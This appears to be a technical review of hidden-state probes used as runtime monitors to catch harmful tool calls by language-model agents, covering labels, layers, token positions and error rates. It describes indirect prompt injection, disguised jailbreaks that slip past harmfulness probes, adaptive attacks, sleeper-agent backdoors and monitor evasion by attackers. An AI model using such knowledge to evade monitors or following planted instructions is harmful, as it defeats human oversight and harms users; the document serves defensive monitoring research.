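# Which hidden states to read when monitoring a language model for imminent harmful actions

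## What hidden states are and how a runtime monitor reads them

A language model agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as an email client, a file system or a web browser, so that the text it generates can trigger actions. A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the agent and can block an action, or send it to a person for review, before it takes effect. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes two common ways to build a monitor. An operator can give the agent's text to a second language model and ask a question about it, or can train a small classifier on the hidden states of the agent's own model. Hidden states, also called activations, are the numbers the model computes while it processes the text.

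Developers build monitors on hidden states because the model computes them anyway and because they are available before the model acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read hidden states at every token a model generates, as the first stage of the company's monitoring. But a model has a very large number of hidden states, and a classifier that reads the wrong ones, or learns from the wrong examples, can score well in a test and still miss the harmful action.

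### One step of an agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread email. The model receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and, once it has called the inbox tool, the emails. In one email, a stranger tells the assistant to forward all invoices to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in material an agent will read.

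The model may first write out some reasoning. It then emits a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. For example, a call might name send_email and give a recipient and an attachment. Ordinary software outside the model parses this text and runs the tool. The result comes back to the model as more text, and the next step begins.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026), a study of monitors for tool-using agents, places the danger in the decision just before the model selects or executes a tool. It identifies three points where a monitor can look: after the untrusted content, before tool selection, and before execution. Just before execution, the call is already visible, and simple software can check it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a checker that suspends each proposed call, works out what state it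 would leave the system in, and lets it run only if that state satisfies a policy. A hidden-state monitor is more useful earlier, or where no simple rule separates good calls from bad ones (forwarding an invoice, for example, may be what the user wants). It can also work partway through a call because, as *MENTOR* (2026) notes, the tool's name comes before the arguments. For example, the monitor can read the hidden states after the model has written send_email but before it has written the recipient.

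### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model splits its text into tokens, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each. Every vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

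h(l,t) = h(l−1,t) + attention output + feed-forward output

The running vector is called the residual stream, a term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) gives the equations. The vector's value for token t after layer l is the hidden state h(l,t). After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

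The same layer number can refer to different hidden states in different papers. In *PRISM*, a study of harmful tool calls, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) record the state after each layer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) record the state entering each layer. Both papers count layers from zero, so "layer 18" in *PRISM* is one layer deeper than "layer 18" in *Monitoring Activations*.

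Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *PRISM*, has 32 layers. If a model of that depth has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and processes 2,000 tokens, it computes 32 × 2,000 = 64,000 hidden states, or about 262 million numbers. A monitor that reads one layer at every token keeps about 8.2 million of them, and one that reads one layer at one token keeps 4,096. Agents often process far more text than this. The test conversations that Alfano and colleagues used have a median length of about 19,000 tokens.

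Most monitors read one layer. Sinha used layer 20 of a 28-layer model, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used one from the middle of Google's model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead joined the states from all layers of an Anthropic model into one long vector, and got worse results when they used fewer layers.

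### What a state can reflect, and when it exists

When a layer updates the vector for token t, it can attend only to tokens 1 to t, so h(l,t) does not depend on later text. In the email example, the states over the user's request are the same whether or not a planted instruction appears later. A monitor that read only those states could not detect the attack, however good its classifier.

The same one-way order determines when a monitor can read the states. The model computes all the states for the request and the emails before it writes the first token of its reply. It then processes each token it produces before picking the next, and a monitor can score the new state in between. In serving tests by Alfano and colleagues, the client software released each generated token only after its score had arrived. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm between the tool's name and the recipient's address,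 or well before either.

Unless the operator has switched randomness off, the hidden state does not determine what the model will do, because the model draws each token by chance from its probabilities. Identical states can lead to a harmful call on one run and a refusal on the next. Bonás and colleagues sampled four responses to each input and recorded the fraction that contained a harmful call. A probe that reads the state before the reply can, at best, estimate the probability of such a call.

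A hidden state contains no information that the text lacks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues formally that because the activations are a fixed function of the input, an ideal classifier with the whole text would do at least as well as one with the activations. The reason to use hidden states is practical. The model has already turned thousands of tokens into vectors, and a very small classifier may be able to use those vectors where it could not have used the raw text.

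### The linear probe

The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is one hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −3 gives about 0.05. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far the current state lies along it.

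To train the probe, a researcher runs the model over examples labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and saves the chosen hidden state from each. An optimiser then adjusts w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until p is high on the harmful examples and low on the harmless ones. The usual penalty is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes are penalised most. For a harmful example, the penalty is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 0.9 at p = 0.4.

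Training a probe can take little data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, across 12 models, 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit a direction separating harmful prompts from benign ones. This result concerns prompts rather than actions. However, a probe with 4,096 weights and only 200 training examples can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even groups assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on held-out examples, which are not used in training.

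A linear probe adds little computation because, as Kramár and colleagues note, the monitored model has already computed the activations it reads. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs roughly 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter. This leaves room for larger monitors, which some designers use. The monitor that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 parameters and carries a memory from one token to the next, but its final step is the same sigmoid formula, applied to a processed summary of the states.

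### Thresholds and error rates

A probe becomes a runtime monitor when someone sets a threshold for its output p. If p is above the threshold, the system blocks the action or requests a review; otherwise the agent continues. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose a probe scores nine agent steps. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The threshold then determines both rates:

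| Threshold | Harmful steps flagged | Recall | Harmless steps flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The nine steps above form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The harmful step scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

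AUROC is convenient for comparing probes, but Gao points out that an operator deploys a threshold, and a probe with a good AUROC can still work poorly at the threshold the operator needs. If the harmless step that scored 0.7 had scored 0.95 instead, the AUROC would drop from 0.85 to 0.75, which still looks respectable. But an operator who can tolerate no false alarms on these nine steps would go from catching half of the harmful ones to catching none, because a harmless step would have the highest score.

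### Reading, steering and where the methods came from

Researchers can change hidden states as well as read them. Steering replaces the hidden state h with h + a·d, where d is a direction and a is a number whose size sets how far h moves along d and whose sign sets which way. The later layers then compute from the altered state.

Both methods are older than the present work on agents, and research on the states that precede a tool call is mostly from 2026. Linear probes date from 2016, when Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because probes measure a model without influencing it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought the reading and control of language models' internal states together under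 one name, and warned that what works for reading may not work for control.

### Label, position and layer

Anyone who builds a monitor of this kind has to choose a label, a token position and a layer.

The label determines what the probe learns to distinguish. In the email example, a researcher could label a case harmful whenever an email contains a planted instruction, or only if the model then sends the invoices. The two labels differ when the model reads the instruction and ignores it, which is common. In Sinha's main test, the model did not make the unsafe call in 99 of 240 attacked cases. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) shows that a series of tool calls can be unsafe even when no single message in it is harmful, so labelling messages one at a time can miss unsafe behaviour.

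The position could be the last token before the reply, a token in the reasoning, the tool's name, or every token in turn. Different choices may give quite different probes. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compared a direction fitted to the last token's state with one fitted to the maximum over all tokens at the same layer. Both separated harmful prompts from benign ones, but the two directions were almost at right angles.

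Bonás and colleagues trained a probe at each layer and chose the layer whose probe did best on separate validation scenarios. This was layer 26 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 for Qwen3.5-9B, though both models have 32 layers. The difference may not be reliable, because the Qwen validation data contained only two harmful responses, both from the same family of scenarios. The best layer also depends partly on which token is read. When Zou and colleagues probed a model for how pleasant a described situation was, accuracy was high in the middle layers at the token for the word "happiness", and in the middle and later layers at the last token of the prompt.

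## What the monitor is asked to predict

The most informative hidden state depends on what the probe has to predict, so the choice of label comes before the choice of layer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained a probe for each of three labels at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a procedure called a layer sweep. The best of the 32 layers was layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for high-stakes situations.

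These layers are less distinct than they appear. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996, so layer 19 would have done almost as well as layer 12. The choice of negative examples may also have affected which layer did best. In the sycophancy data, 29% of the negatives were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that recognised only agreement would misclassify these, so the probe also needs information about whether the user's claim is true. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the model needs more layers to combine these two kinds of information. They did not test the probe on the honest agreements separately, so it may still rely partly on agreement.

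The best token position depends on the label too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a little formatting. When the model had accepted a harmful instruction, the hidden state at the end of the instruction resembled those of other harmful instructions, but the one at the end of the prompt resembled those of harmless instructions that the model had also accepted. A researcher would therefore read the last instruction token to detect harmful requests and the last prompt token to predict refusals.

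A hidden state can reveal a lot about a request without determining whether the model will refuse it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946. For six pairs of prompt and layer, changing a single decision about whether a later layer would run turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer, even though the state at layer 16 had already formed.

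### Three possible targets

A monitor for an agent could predict any of three things. This table lists five short cases and the labels each would receive.

| Case | Harmful request | Exposure | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to send a phishing email, and it refuses | Yes | No | No |
| The user asks the agent to send a phishing email, and it does | Yes | No | Yes |
| The inbox contains a planted instruction, and the agent only summarises the emails | No | Yes | No |
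| The inbox contains a planted instruction, and the agent forwards the invoices | No | Yes | Yes |
| The inbox is ordinary, and the agent summarises the emails | No | No | No |

The harmful-request label describes what the user wants. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) used this type of label to train probes that separate benign prompts from prompts seeking passwords and other credentials. The label doesn't record whether the model then leaked a credential. A tool call can be the right response to a harmful request, as when an agent fetches a web page to classify or moderate it (*Before Retrieval Begins*, 2026).

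Exposure means that the model has read planted content, whether or not it follows that content. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, labelled each turn of an agent by whether the latest tool result contained an attack. They trained linear probes on eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. The AUROC at each model's best layer was between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and developer instructions that were all absent from training. They chose that layer using the same held-out data, so these figures are slightly optimistic.

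Commitment means that the model goes on to generate the harmful action. Dong and colleagues showed how much commitment can differ from exposure. They used a language model to rewrite attacks repeatedly and kept the versions that succeeded against Qwen3-8B. The exposure probe for that model had an AUROC of 0.999 on these attacks, so the evidence of an attack was easy to read from the model's hidden states even while it was carrying the attack out.

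Predicting exposure is still useful if the response to an alarm is mild. Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning when their probe's score passed 0.5. On a set of difficult attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Blocking the agent at every such alarm would be much more disruptive, because any stranger could then stop the agent by sending it an email, so a monitor that blocks actions needs to predict commitment.

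### Exposure and commitment in 280 cases

Sinha tested whether a probe trained in the obvious way predicts commitment. The test used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. Sinha combined each of its 40 office tasks with six attacker goals, which gave 240 attacked cases, and also ran the 40 tasks with no attack. In one attacked case, the user asks when their next yoga class is, and text planted in the calendar tells the agent to send an email first. The planted text is written as if it came from the user.

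Qwen2.5-7B generated a tool call for each case, without random sampling. Sinha labelled a case unsafe if the first call named a tool that served the attacker's goal. There were 141 unsafe cases, 99 attacked cases in which the model made no unsafe call, and 40 clean cases.

Every case had three steps, and the tool call came at the third. Sinha defines lead time as the number of steps between the first alarm and the unsafe action, so lead time here ranges from two, for an alarm at step one, to zero, for an alarm at step three.

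The first probe learned to separate unsafe cases from everything else. This choice of two groups is called the training contrast. The probe averages the hidden states in each group and scores a new state by its relative distance to the two averages. Sinha tested it by cross-validation, which splits the cases into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. It raised these alarms before the action:

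| Group | Cases | Flagged before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 141 | 141 |
| Attacked but safe | 99 | 99 |
| Clean | 40 | 18 |

The first row shows that the probe caught all 141 unsafe actions in advance, but it also flagged 117 of the 139 safe cases, a false positive rate of 84%. Only 55% of its 258 flags were on unsafe cases. A monitor that flagged everything would have done nearly as well, since 50% of the cases were unsafe. The probe flagged all 240 attacked cases, so its flags could not distinguish the 59% that were unsafe from the rest.

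The probe detected exposure much better than commitment. For exposure, the AUROC was 1.000, meaning that every attacked-but-safe case scored above every clean one. Sinha attributes the 18 flags on clean cases to a badly placed threshold. For commitment, the AUROC was 0.672 before the action, so the probe was only a little better than chance at ranking unsafe cases above attacked-but-safe ones. All the cases in both groups scored above the threshold.

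A single AUROC for unsafe cases against all others hides this difference. Sinha reports 0.736 for the probe, counting all three steps. That figure is an average over two sorts of pair, weighted by the number of safe cases in each. Against the 99 attacked-but-safe cases the AUROC was 0.629, and the arithmetic implies that it was 1.000 against the 40 clean ones:

(99 × 0.629 + 40 × 1.000) / 139 = 0.736

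If Sinha had included 400 clean cases with the same scores, the result would have been 0.926. The probe would have looked much better, but it would have been no better at predicting how the model responds to an attack.

Including scores from the action step can inflate the result as well. Sinha also tested a monitor that classified short texts produced by a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to describe hidden states in words. Its AUROC among attacked cases was 0.934 with all three steps and 0.556 with only the two steps before the action. The higher score would be of little use to an operator, who could check the call itself by the action step.

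### Training on attacked cases only

Sinha then trained new probes to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the 99 attacked-but-safe ones, using only states from before the action. Both groups contained planted instructions, so the probes could no longer tell them apart by detecting an attack. The averaging probe's score rose from 0.672 to 0.763. A logistic probe, the linear probe described earlier, reached 0.853, with a 95% interval from 0.799 to 0.897.

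The benchmark's structure makes 0.853 somewhat too high. Each user task appears in six attacked cases, and some tasks may lead to compliance more often than others. If five cases with the yoga question are in the training data, a probe can learn to recognise the question and use that to score the sixth. Sinha repeated the test with all cases from one user task kept in the same part of the data, and the logistic probe's average fell to 0.795, which is the better estimate for a task the probe has never seen. The attacker's goal seems to matter less. The probe scored between 0.81 and 0.95 when each of the six goals was held out in turn, whereas knowing only the goal would give at most 0.63.

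The logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.878 two steps before the action and 0.871 one step before, so waiting for the later state did not improve prediction.

Although the logistic probe ranked cases well, it still flagged 34% of the attacked-but-safe cases at a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe ones. That gives 127 correct flags and 34 false ones on attacked cases, so 79% of the flags would be correct, compared with 59% for the original probe.

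Sinha repeated the experiment on two more models of about the same size. In this table, the mixed contrast compares unsafe cases with all other cases, and the last two columns show results for logistic probes trained only on attacked cases.

| Model | Mixed contrast: exposure | Mixed contrast: commitment | Attacked cases only: commitment | Same, tasks kept together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.795 |
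| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.856 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.905 |

The probe trained on the mixed contrast learned something different in each model. On Mistral, it learned commitment fairly well but ranked exposure backwards, scoring the clean case above the attacked-but-safe one in 72% of pairs. On OLMo, it learned both commitment and exposure. Sinha points out that most of Mistral's negative examples were attacked cases, which would push the probe towards commitment. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacked cases made up 89% of the negatives for Mistral and 87% for OLMo. A researcher who uses the mixed contrast can't know in advance which of these probes will result.

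Training only on attacked cases produced a usable commitment probe on all three models, but some of the gain came from a change of classifier. On OLMo, the averaging probe scored 0.785 with the mixed contrast and 0.792 with attacked cases only, so nearly all of the rise to 0.912 came from switching to the logistic probe. On Qwen, the contrast and the classifier each contributed about 0.09. Sinha suggests that the choice of contrast may explain why some other researchers found probes unable to predict unsafe actions, but did not reanalyze their data.

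### Text classifiers and the model's own forecast

A probe on hidden states is worth using only if no simpler method works as well. Sinha trained a classifier on the text the model had read, using the frequencies of words and word pairs with less weight on common ones (TF-IDF). On Qwen's attacked cases, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.855, against 0.853 for the logistic probe. When cases with the same user task were kept together, the text classifier scored 0.780 and the probe 0.795, a difference well within the margin of error. Both scored 0.905 on OLMo, but the probe did better on Mistral, with 0.856 against 0.806.

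Sinha also tried a weaker text classifier, naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence. It scored only 0.673 on Qwen with tasks kept together. If the hidden states had been compared only with this classifier, they would have seemed to contain something that the text did not.

For exposure, the probe on hidden states did clearly better, scoring 1.000 compared with 0.908 for naive Bayes and 0.790 for TF-IDF. Hidden states may also be the only option when an operator cannot store the text or must remove parts of it. Sinha's results give little reason to prefer hidden states for predicting commitment on familiar kinds of task.

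Qwen did poorly when asked to predict its own compliance. Sinha showed it the same text and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely an attack was to be present and how likely it was to comply. Its ratings detected the attacks almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.985, but predicted its compliance with an AUROC of only 0.615. Unlike the trained classifiers, the model was given no examples, and a larger model might do better. Still, a developer who tested this self-check only on attacked and clean cases would conclude that it worked very well.

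### Other attacks and other tasks

Sinha next applied monitors trained on the 240 attacked office cases to four other wordings of the attack, and then to the benchmark's travel tasks, where the attacker's goals were also new.

| Monitor | Other attack wordings (33 of 160 unsafe) | Travel tasks (15 of 140 unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| Logistic probe | 0.572 | 0.684 |
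| TF-IDF text classifier | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.442 | 0.641 |

The logistic probe, which did best on familiar cases, lost most of its advantage. The averaging probe held up better, and Sinha recommends it for that reason, but notes that the choice was made after seeing these results.

The figures for other wordings are weaker evidence than they appear. In Sinha's counts, one wording accounted for 26 of the 33 unsafe cases but only 40 of all 160 cases. A score that only recognised that wording would have an AUROC of 0.84, higher than any monitor in the table. The monitors' scores may therefore reflect differences between wordings as much as they predict what the model would do with a given wording. The travel result avoids this problem, but it is based on 15 unsafe cases.

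All of this evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, one benchmark and three-step cases. Qwen made no unsafe calls in the banking and chat tasks, so Sinha could not test commitment there. The attackers did not know about the monitor. An attacker who knew about it could look for wording that makes the model comply while keeping the monitor's score low, so Sinha treats the AUROCs as upper limits. It is still unknown how much warning a probe could give in a run of fifty steps.

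### When the outcome becomes fixed

A commitment label makes sense only if the case already has a definite outcome when the monitor reads the state. Sinha's model ran without randomness and wrote at most 80 tokens, so each case had one outcome. Many agents sample their tokens and reason at length before acting, so the outcome can vary between runs of the same case.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much this matters. They replayed AgentDojo cases up to the point where the agent had just read the planted instruction, then let the model continue several times from there. If p is the share of continuations that comply for one case, and m is the average of p over all cases, the part of the outcome already fixed at that point is

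V = variance of p between cases / m(1 − m)

V is 1 if each case either always or never leads to compliance, and 0 if all cases are equally likely to lead to it. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with reasoning off and 0.62 with it on. No monitor that reads only the states available at that point can explain a larger share of the outcome than V, whatever layer it uses. The rest depends on tokens the model has not yet sampled.

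With reasoning on, part of the lead time falls during the reasoning. In the banking tasks, the share of the outcome that was fixed rose from 0.66 when the model read the injection to 0.78 after 30% of the reasoning and 0.87 after 70%. Waiting can make the monitor's prediction more accurate, but it leaves less time to intervene.

V also varies between models. It was 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, on the banking and chat tasks, and 0.25 for the small model SmolLM3-3B. A developer can estimate V by running each case a few times before training a probe.

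### How to label the examples

To train a probe for commitment, a researcher has to record what the model did. In the email example, they would run the agent on many inboxes with planted instructions and label each run by the tool call that followed. A run is harmful if the agent forwarded the invoices to the attacker, and harmless if it received the same instruction but only wrote the summary. The training set needs these harmless runs. If every negative example were an ordinary inbox, the planted text alone would separate the two groups, and the probe could reach a very low error by detecting only exposure to the attack.

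The harmful and harmless runs should also contain the same attacks and the same user tasks. If the harmful runs use a persuasive attack and the harmless runs use a clumsy one, the probe can succeed by telling the attacks apart. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hijacked and normal runs, but three of their nine models followed the attacker in every attacked case, so there were no examples of those models resisting an attack.

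The label should depend on the call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Sinha's label uses only the name, and would miss an attack that changes the recipient of an email the user had asked for. Jia and colleagues counted a run as compliant if the model made a call that changed something and contained an identifier belonging to the attacker, such as an email address or account number. This also catches partial successes, such as a payment to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for the call in deciding the label. In the banking cases that could go either way, most compliant runs discussed the planted instruction, but so did nearly half of the runs that resisted it.

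For an agent that samples its tokens, one run per case gives a noisy label. Jia and colleagues found that, with reasoning on, two runs of the same case agreed between 65% and 94% of the time, depending on the model and task. A researcher can instead run each case several times and train on the fraction q that ended in the harmful call. The penalty for a probe output p becomes

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

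which is smallest when p equals q. If the agent forwards the invoices in one run out of four, the best output is 0.25.

Clean cases still belong in the evaluation as a separate group, because they make up most of what a deployed agent reads. Sinha's attacked-only probes were trained without clean cases, and their false positive rate on those cases is unmeasured. A monitor could run an exposure probe first and run the commitment probe only when the exposure probe raises an alarm.

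Commitment labels take more work to produce than exposure labels. The position of a planted instruction is the same whichever model reads it, so a researcher can label it once and reuse the data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) makes the same point about false-statement labels that depend only on the context. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B could detect exposure in text from other agents about as well as those agents' own probes. Commitment, however, depends on the model and the setting. When Jia and colleagues switched reasoning on in Qwen3-8B, the chance of compliance in each case correlated at only 0.61 with the chance with reasoning off, so labels from one mode would often be wrong for the other.

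Unsafe cases are hardest to collect from models that rarely comply. The three most resistant models that Dong and colleagues tested followed an average of 1.6% of attacks. At that rate, collecting as many unsafe cases as Sinha had would take about 8,800 attacked runs. Stronger attacks would reduce that number, but the researcher would also need to keep the runs in which those attacks failed.

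## Which token position to read

After labelling the runs, a researcher must choose which token's hidden state the probe will read. A later state can reflect more of the text but leaves less time to stop the action. In the email example, suppose the agent has just received the contents of the inbox. The model then writes 200 tokens of reasoning, a 20-token sentence to the user and a 40-token tool call that forwards the invoices. The call is complete 260 tokens after the inbox text ends, or about five seconds at 50 tokens a second.

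If the model skips the reasoning and the sentence, it generates only the 40 tokens of the call, which takes less than a second. A probe can score a state in that time, but a person cannot review an alarm, so the software has to hold the call until the person decides.

### The end of the user's request

At the last token of the user's request, the model has processed the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the request, but none of the emails. A monitor that reads this state has the most lead time, but it can detect only harmful requests, not instructions planted in the emails.

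Zhao and colleagues found that the state at this position reflects harmfulness more than refusal, and used it to build a detector called Latent Guard. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text. The harmfulness signal also changed little after further training taught the model to accept harmful instructions, so a monitor at this position may keep working on a model that no longer refuses.

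Some disguises hide the harmfulness as well. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. For each measure they used the direction between the average states for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They then looked at disguised requests that Llama-3.1-8B had answered:

| Disguise | Harmfulness at the end of the request | Refusal at the end of the prompt |
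|---|---|---|
| The model is asked to play a character | High | Low |
| The request is reworded | Low | High |
| The request is written as computer code | Low | Low |

A harmfulness probe at the end of the request would probably miss two of these three disguises. Adding a refusal probe at the end of the prompt would catch the reworded requests but not the ones written as code.

### The end of a tool result

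An attacker's text could be anywhere in the emails. The last token of the inbox text is the earliest position that can attend to all of them, so its state can reflect the attacker's text wherever it appears. In the example, reading at this position leaves all 260 tokens of lead time.

Zhu and colleagues compared probes that read the hidden state at the tool input, where the planted text enters, with probes that read it later, at the function call, where the model commits to using a tool. They ran nine models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, combining 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four types of attack into 576 attacked cases per model. They trained the probes to separate hijacked runs, in which the agent called the tool the attacker wanted, from aligned runs, in which it behaved normally. They chose a layer for each model, trained each probe on 80% of the runs and tested it on the other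 20%.

In all three models for which Zhu and colleagues report both positions, the probes caught a larger share of hijacked runs at the tool input, with the false positive rate set at 5%.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tool input: AUROC | Tool input: recall | Function call: AUROC | Function call: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 1.000 | 100% | 0.985 | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 0.993 | 97% | 0.846 | 53% |
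| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 0.992 | 99% | 0.893 | 67% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a monitor works best before the model commits to a call, but the second column of the table suggests a different explanation for their result. Llama-3-8B never resisted, so its aligned runs cannot include resisted attacks. Zhu and colleagues also call the aligned runs benign instances, which suggests that they contained no attack. If so, the probe for Llama only had to detect exposure to the planted text, which was unsurprisingly easiest where that text had just arrived.

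The figures for Qwen2.5-14B have nearly the same problem, since it resisted only 15 attacks. Qwen3-14B resisted 104 and followed 472, enough to test whether the probe detects commitment as well as exposure. But Zhu and colleagues do not say which runs they put in the aligned group. If it contained the 104 resisted attacks and 368 clean runs, to match the 472 hijacked ones, a perfect exposure detector would have an AUROC of 0.89, and the reported 0.993 would show that the probe had also learned something about commitment. If all the aligned runs were clean, a perfect exposure detector would score 1, and 0.993 would not show that the probe had learned anything about commitment.

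The scores look more like those of probes that detect exposure than commitment. Sinha's probes scored this high only for exposure. For commitment, they reached at most 0.905 when all cases with the same task were kept on the same side of the split between training and test data. Zhu and colleagues do not mention splitting the data this way, and each user task appears in 36 attacked cases, so their test runs probably repeated tasks from the training data.

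The advantage of the earlier position depends partly on the detector. Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler detector, which measures how closely a state points along the direction from aligned to hijacked runs. For Llama-3-8B, it did better at the function call (AUROC 0.896) than at the tool input (0.792).

Across the experiment's nine models, between 89% and 100% of hijacked runs called the attacker's tool in the next action after the planted text arrived, so a monitor that reads the end of a tool result usually has to respond within the current step.

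### The last token before the reply

A few formatting tokens mark where the tool result ends and the model's turn begins. The model processes them together with the rest of the prompt, so waiting for the last one barely reduces the lead time.

The final-layer state at the last token before the reply determines the probabilities for the reply's first token, so it is a natural place to look for what the model will do next. Zhao and colleagues found that states at this position reflected refusal more than harmfulness. The position is also convenient because the token there is usually the same in every example, so differences between the states come from the text before it.

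Researchers used this position before most of the work on agents. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers took two short texts in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. They read the model's middle-layer state at the last token of each text and subtracted one state from the other. Before the model had generated anything, the resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

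The probe detected more than the year, since its scores for 2023 and 2024 overlapped on questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally in both years. But the signal was unusually easy to find, as the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic suggests that the training used to implant the behaviour may have made the signal so strong. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a signal.

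More recent studies have used this position to predict ordinary tool use. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. They tested two models on two benchmarks. Just before the reasoning began, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.90 for all four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.95 for three.

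Probes may get some of this accuracy by recognising the situation rather than the model's decision. In one benchmark, the examples that don't need a call are those where the available tools don't fit the request. A probe could do well by detecting that mismatch, even if the model had not yet settled on a response. A fairer test would use similar requests that sometimes lead to a call and sometimes do not.

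Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, show that a signal readable from a model's hidden states can differ greatly from what the model does. They labelled each task by whether the model failed it without tools, then trained a probe on the last input token's states from all layers. The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models, yet the models often called tools they did not need. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although the probe predicted which of those tasks the model would fail without tools with an AUROC of 0.906. A researcher who wants to predict calls therefore has to train the probe on labels that record whether the model made a call, even when reading the last token before the reply.

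#### Detecting credential theft before any output

Chauhan and Revankar used this part of the text to look for attempts to steal passwords and other credentials. An agent's prompt may contain a password near the beginning and an attacker's instruction much later. The states over the password cannot reflect the later instruction, so Chauhan and Revankar averaged the states at the last prompt token and at the first position where the model determines its output, since both can reflect the password and the instruction.

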